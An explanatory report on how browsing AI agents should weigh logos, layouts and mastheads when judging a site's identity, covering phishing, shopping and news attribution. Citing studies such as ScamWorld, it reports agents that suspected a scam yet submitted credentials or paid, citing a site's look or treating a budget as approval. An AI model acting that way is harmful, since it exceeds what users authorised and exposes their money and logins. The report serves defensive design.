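Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers keep a record of where every piece of information came from. For news, the harness could store each passage with the domain the browser reported, and ordinary software could print that domain next to the claim in the answer. The user would see `lanternreports.example` beside a story credited to the Daily Lantern. This would block no tasks and require no approval, but it would help only users who noticed the mismatch.

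A stricter harness could credit a newspaper only if a maintained list linked that newspaper to the page's domain. Otherwise, it would name only the domain. An outdated list would leave a genuine newspaper uncredited, but the user would still get the news.

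## Should an agent trust a logo or layout that it cannot verify?

If a harness attributes a page to a newspaper only when a list links that newspaper to the page's domain, the masthead doesn't count as evidence. Developers could be more lenient by treating a familiar logo as weak evidence, or by accepting it on its own when a mistake would do little harm.

### Three positions

The strictest position is that appearance should never count as evidence of a site's identity. No source cited here says exactly that, but several come close. Chromium's guidelines recommend showing the origin whenever someone is using a web page, because Chrome uses it to help people decide whether to enter a password or trust a site's information. An old W3C draft on security indicators warns browser makers not to put a site's own icon near security information, because counterfeit sites use a padlock as their icon.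 In an interview with Education Week (2021), Sam Wineburg, who studies how people judge online information, criticised readers for "thinking that they can determine what something is by looking at it".

A more moderate position treats appearance as weak evidence that an agent should weigh alongside other evidence. *PhishDebate* (2025) describes a detector that uses several language-model agents. One looks for misuse of brand names and logos in the address and content, while another examines the wording. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* calls appearance "a strong and fairly stable signal" of impersonation, because brands rarely change their look and attackers have good reason to copy it faithfully. Both systems use appearance mainly to find copies. The further claim that a good logo makes a page more likely to be genuine is this report's reconstruction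 of the position.

The third position is that trust should depend on the stakes. Appearance may be enough for casual reading, but not for payment, login or attribution. The closest source for this view is the W3C draft, which calls for robust security indicators in medium- and high-risk situations and discusses "pure display" separately. Applying that division to agents, and counting attribution among the riskier uses, is also a reconstruction.

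### When a logo changes nothing

Suppose an agent follows a link in an email to a login page for Harbour Bank, the invented bank. Before looking at the page, the agent puts the odds of a copy at 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. Let $C$ mean that the page is a copy, $G$ that it is genuine and $L$ that it shows the bank's logo. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(C \mid L)}{P(G \mid L)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(L \mid C)}{P(L \mid G)}.$$

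If 95% of copies and 95% of genuine pages show the logo, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A missing logo would not change the odds either, because 5% of each group lack one.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis similarly argues that realistic fake videos reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris explains Fallis's comparison with snakes in *Real Fakes* (2022). Coral snakes are venomous, but some harmless king snakes have similar colouring, so where there are many of these king snakes, the colouring is weaker evidence that a snake is dangerous.

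The browser padlock became a weaker sign that a site was genuine as more phishing sites acquired one. TechBeacon's *How do you protect your users against phishing?* reports that 49% of phishing sites had a padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. If 90% of genuine login pages had one in both years, seeing a padlock would have reduced the odds of phishing by 72% in 2017 but by only 46% in 2018. By 2023, according to Bitdefender, most phishing sites used HTTPS.

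Copies can show a brand's logo less often than genuine pages do. The language models in *PhishGen* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing pages, reproduced a brand's text in 84.4% of cases but its logo in only 18.2%, and never reproduced the Wells Fargo logo. If copies of Harbour Bank's page were like these, and 95% of its genuine pages had the logo, seeing the logo would lower the odds that a page is a copy from 1:4 to about 1:21. A missing logo would raise them to about 4:1.

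These figures are the best argument for counting appearance as evidence, but an agent could not depend on them for long. Attackers can add a logo to a page with almost no effort. If many agents began to trust pages with logos, attackers would have a reason to include them, and the two rates would soon be close again.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings. Norms may protect mastheads too. Most pages with a newspaper's masthead probably belong to the newspaper, partly because law and ordinary honesty discourage everyone else from using it. This lowers the first fraction on the right of the formula, the odds of a copy before the agent looks at the page, but it doesn't help the agent tell a copy from the original.

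Harris argues that the threat from fakes depends on people's motives for making them as well as their ability to do so. By that reasoning, an agent should initially treat a page that looks like a bank's login page as more likely to be a copy than one that looks like a village bakery's home page, even though the bakery's logo is just as easy to copy.

### A logo as a claim to check

Even when a logo alone doesn't change the odds that a page is genuine, it indicates which organisation the page supposedly belongs to. The agent can then compare that organisation's domain with the page's, as reference-based detectors do.

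A domain other than `harbourbank.example` is suspicious when the page shows Harbour Bank's logo above a login form, but not in itself, since nearly every page on the web is outside that domain. Suppose that 2% of the bank's genuine login pages and 99.9% of copies are on domains missing from the agent's list. If the odds that a page is a copy start at 1:4, a domain missing from the list raises them by a factor of about 50, to about 12:1. A domain on the list lowers them from 1:4 to about 1:3,900.

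If a page shows no logo or name, the agent has no claimed identity to check. Zhang and colleagues describe a page aimed at Korean speakers that asked for an email address and password and warned of a restricted account, but named no organisation. Older detectors that rely on logos caught at most about 12% of pages like this. Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the working phishing pages in *PhishGen* and missed almost all of those without logos. An agent should not treat the lack of a mismatch on such a page as a sign that the page is safe. Not knowing which organisation the password is for is a good reason not to enter one.

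An agent should not trust a page because it looks convincing, but it may use the page's appearance to work out whom the page claims to represent, and may treat oddities as warnings. These warnings matter because page content often reveals a fraud. Wu and colleagues found that in ScamWorld, only 3.2% of the responses in which agents detected a scam cited the web address alone.

An agent that follows this rule gives up the small reassurance that a logo might sometimes offer. That seems reasonable, because a model may give the logo too much weight. Models already favour familiar sources, and Khan and colleagues found that telling them not to made little difference.

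### When is acting worth the risk?

Suppose buying from a cheaper shop saves the user $5, but the user loses $500 if the shop is fraudulent. If $p$ is the chance of fraud, buying pays on average only when

$$5(1-p) > 500p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < \frac{5}{505} \approx 0.99\%.$$

At a 0.5% chance of fraud, the user gains about $2.50 per purchase on average. At 2%, the user loses about $5.10.

An agent rarely knows whether the chance of fraud is 0.5% or 2%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the agent would need a record of about 300 similar purchases with no fraud. Deciding which purchases are similar is also hard, since a shop found through an advertisement may be much riskier than one the user has bookmarked. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a long record can go out of date.

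The model's own doubts are a poor substitute for such a record. On 105 ScamWorld tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. In 817 of the 1,700 runs in which an agent detected a scam, it stopped before any of the decisive evidence was on the screen. Those agents were right to stop, but their warnings were not precise estimates of risk.

The agent can check the shop before deciding. Suppose a check takes 20 cents' worth of time, catches nine frauds in ten and never blocks a genuine shop. When the chance of fraud is 0.5%, checking first raises the average gain from about $2.50 to $4.50. The check is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 2,250, so an agent can know that it should check even if it can't tell whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%.

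### Objections to a strict rule

#### People rely on appearance

An agent that never trusted a logo or layout it could not verify would be stricter than most people are. Slides from Chromium's security researchers quote people who trusted a page because it was familiar or because its address looked like a Google address. In *PhishGen*, a missing or broken logo was the third most common reason people gave for their judgements of phishing pages.

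People who rely on appearance often judge badly, even when they are well educated. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford students compare two medical websites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites had logos and mottos.

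Every fact checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while most students chose the College's. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well they described the College, fact checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. The fact checkers did better because they quickly left the page, one after eight seconds, to find out who ran it. An agent can easily run the same search, so it has less reason than a busy person to rely on a logo.

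The College was using its own domain and not impersonating anyone, so its site would have passed a domain check. An agent looking for reliable medical advice therefore also has to find out what kind of organisation runs a site.

#### Small sites have no stronger proof

A new shop or local newspaper may have only its website to show that it is legitimate. If agents ignored appearance, they might send all their business to large companies.

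However, an unfamiliar logo does not prove identity either. A small shop trading under its own name does not claim to be anyone else, so the agent has no reason to reject it under the strict rule. The agent still needs to know whether the shop is honest, and an attractive design doesn't show that, because a fraudster can buy or generate one just as good.

The agent should also avoid treating a lack of information as evidence of dishonesty. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model rated an obscure site's credibility as low because it couldn't find any information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated the site low, but by the same reasoning the model would give a low rating to every honest site that is new or little known.

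A better response is to reduce the possible loss. If a payment method with refunds cuts the cost of fraud from $500 to $50, buying for a $5 saving saves money on average as long as the chance of fraud is below about 9%. The agent could then try a small shop without treating its logo as proof that it is genuine.

#### Refusals have costs

An agent that keeps stopping is not much use. Harris similarly argues that people can protect themselves from fakes by using only channels they trust, but that they then miss true information elsewhere.

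An agent that doesn't trust a logo can still attempt the task by looking up the domain, opening a saved address or asking the user. The login tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that much of the downside of caution comes from missing reference data. Developers can supply that data, though no list covers every organisation.

### Three tasks

| Task | Appearance never counts | Appearance is weak evidence | Appearance suffices when stakes are low |
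|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in to a bank | Sign in only on the bank's domain | The logo helps slightly, but should not outweigh a wrong domain | Sign in only on the bank's domain |
| Buying from an unfamiliar shop | Browse, but ignore the design when deciding whether to pay | A professional design counts slightly in the shop's favour | Browse freely, but check before paying |
| Quoting a news report | Credit the newspaper only after verifying the source | The masthead makes the newspaper a more likely source | Read freely, but check before crediting the newspaper |

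The first and third positions lead to nearly the same behaviour. An agent can read an article or compare prices without deciding who runs the site, so it doesn't need to trust the logo for either task. The positions would differ more if the third let the agent believe an article because of its masthead, since even casual reading could then leave the user with a false belief.

#### Signing in to a bank

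Signing in is the easiest case, because the user normally has a saved login and a mistake could be very harmful. 1Password's integration with Claude applies the usual check that the page's domain matches the one saved with the login, and the agent stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the form before the agent starts reading the page again.

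Agents left to decide for themselves can use a site's appearance to justify ignoring their suspicions. In the experiment reported in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, some suspicious agents justified submitting the data by saying that the site looked like a real bank login page. Others relied on text in the form that described it as secure. If the password manager offers no login, the agent should open the bank's saved address or ask the user, even if the page looks familiar.

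Some researchers would not give agents this task at all for now. David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington warned in 2026 that people should not trust a browser agent to protect their information if the agent can access their bank or email logins.

#### Buying from an unfamiliar shop

An agent may be especially inclined to trust a site's appearance when it has little else to go on. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers are using AI to produce convincing copies of real shops, and that shopping agents often can't tell them apart. A professional design is therefore even weaker evidence of a real business than it was when producing one took time and money.

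If a site shows a known brand's logo, the agent can at least check whether the site belongs to that brand. If the brand is unknown, the agent needs either evidence from outside the site, such as independent reviews, or a payment method that limits the loss.

The user's request doesn't show that a site is genuine either. Of the 354 deceived ScamWorld agents that had expressed concern, 317 cited the request as their reason for going ahead. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or payments to private individuals, although a $200 budget doesn't mean the user has approved whoever is asking for the money. After raising a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs, compared with 3 of 360 runs that involved passwords, card details or wallet access. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the important terms of a transaction before the final action.

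#### Quoting a news report

An agent can safely open the flood story at `lanternreports.example`, which has the masthead of the invented Daily Lantern. The risk comes when the agent tells the user that the Daily Lantern published the story. A system that judges stakes by the agent's actions might class that statement as harmless, but if the story is forged, the agent has given it the newspaper's reputation. Guardio wrote of the Wells Fargo test that Comet "effectively vouched for the phishing page", and an agent that credits a forged article to a real newspaper does much the same.

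### How to attribute a page that nobody has verified

The agent can report what the page claims without endorsing the claim. Its wording should depend on what it has established.

| What the agent knows | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|
| An independent source links the domain to the newspaper | "The Daily Lantern reported a flood." |
| Nothing confirms or rules out a link | "A page at `lanternreports.example` presents itself as the Daily Lantern and reports a flood. I could not confirm that the newspaper runs it." |
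| The newspaper says the site is not its own | "A page at `lanternreports.example` uses the Daily Lantern's name, but the newspaper says it does not run the site." |

If an agent can't confirm that a domain belongs to the newspaper named on the page, it can give the user both the name and the domain, because someone who knows the newspaper may be able to tell.

An agent's conclusions have to reflect its uncertainty about a source. In another example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, the Llama model rated `witneygazette.com` as medium credibility because "it appears to be a local news website". The researchers say this assumption was incorrect and led to the wrong rating. The model hedged with "appears" but still based its rating on the assumption. An agent could make the same mistake if it described the flood story's source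 cautiously, then treated the flood as confirmed because a newspaper had reported it.

Users who pass the story on may also forget the qualification and remember only the Daily Lantern. Putting the domain first may help, though none of the experiments on source preference tested this wording. The agent should reserve "presents itself as" for sources it could not verify, because users would soon stop noticing the phrase if they saw it with every newspaper.

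*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers, treats the label naming a source and the evidence for a claim as separate things to evaluate. If the agent can't establish who published the flood story, it should give it no more weight than the same words on an anonymous page.
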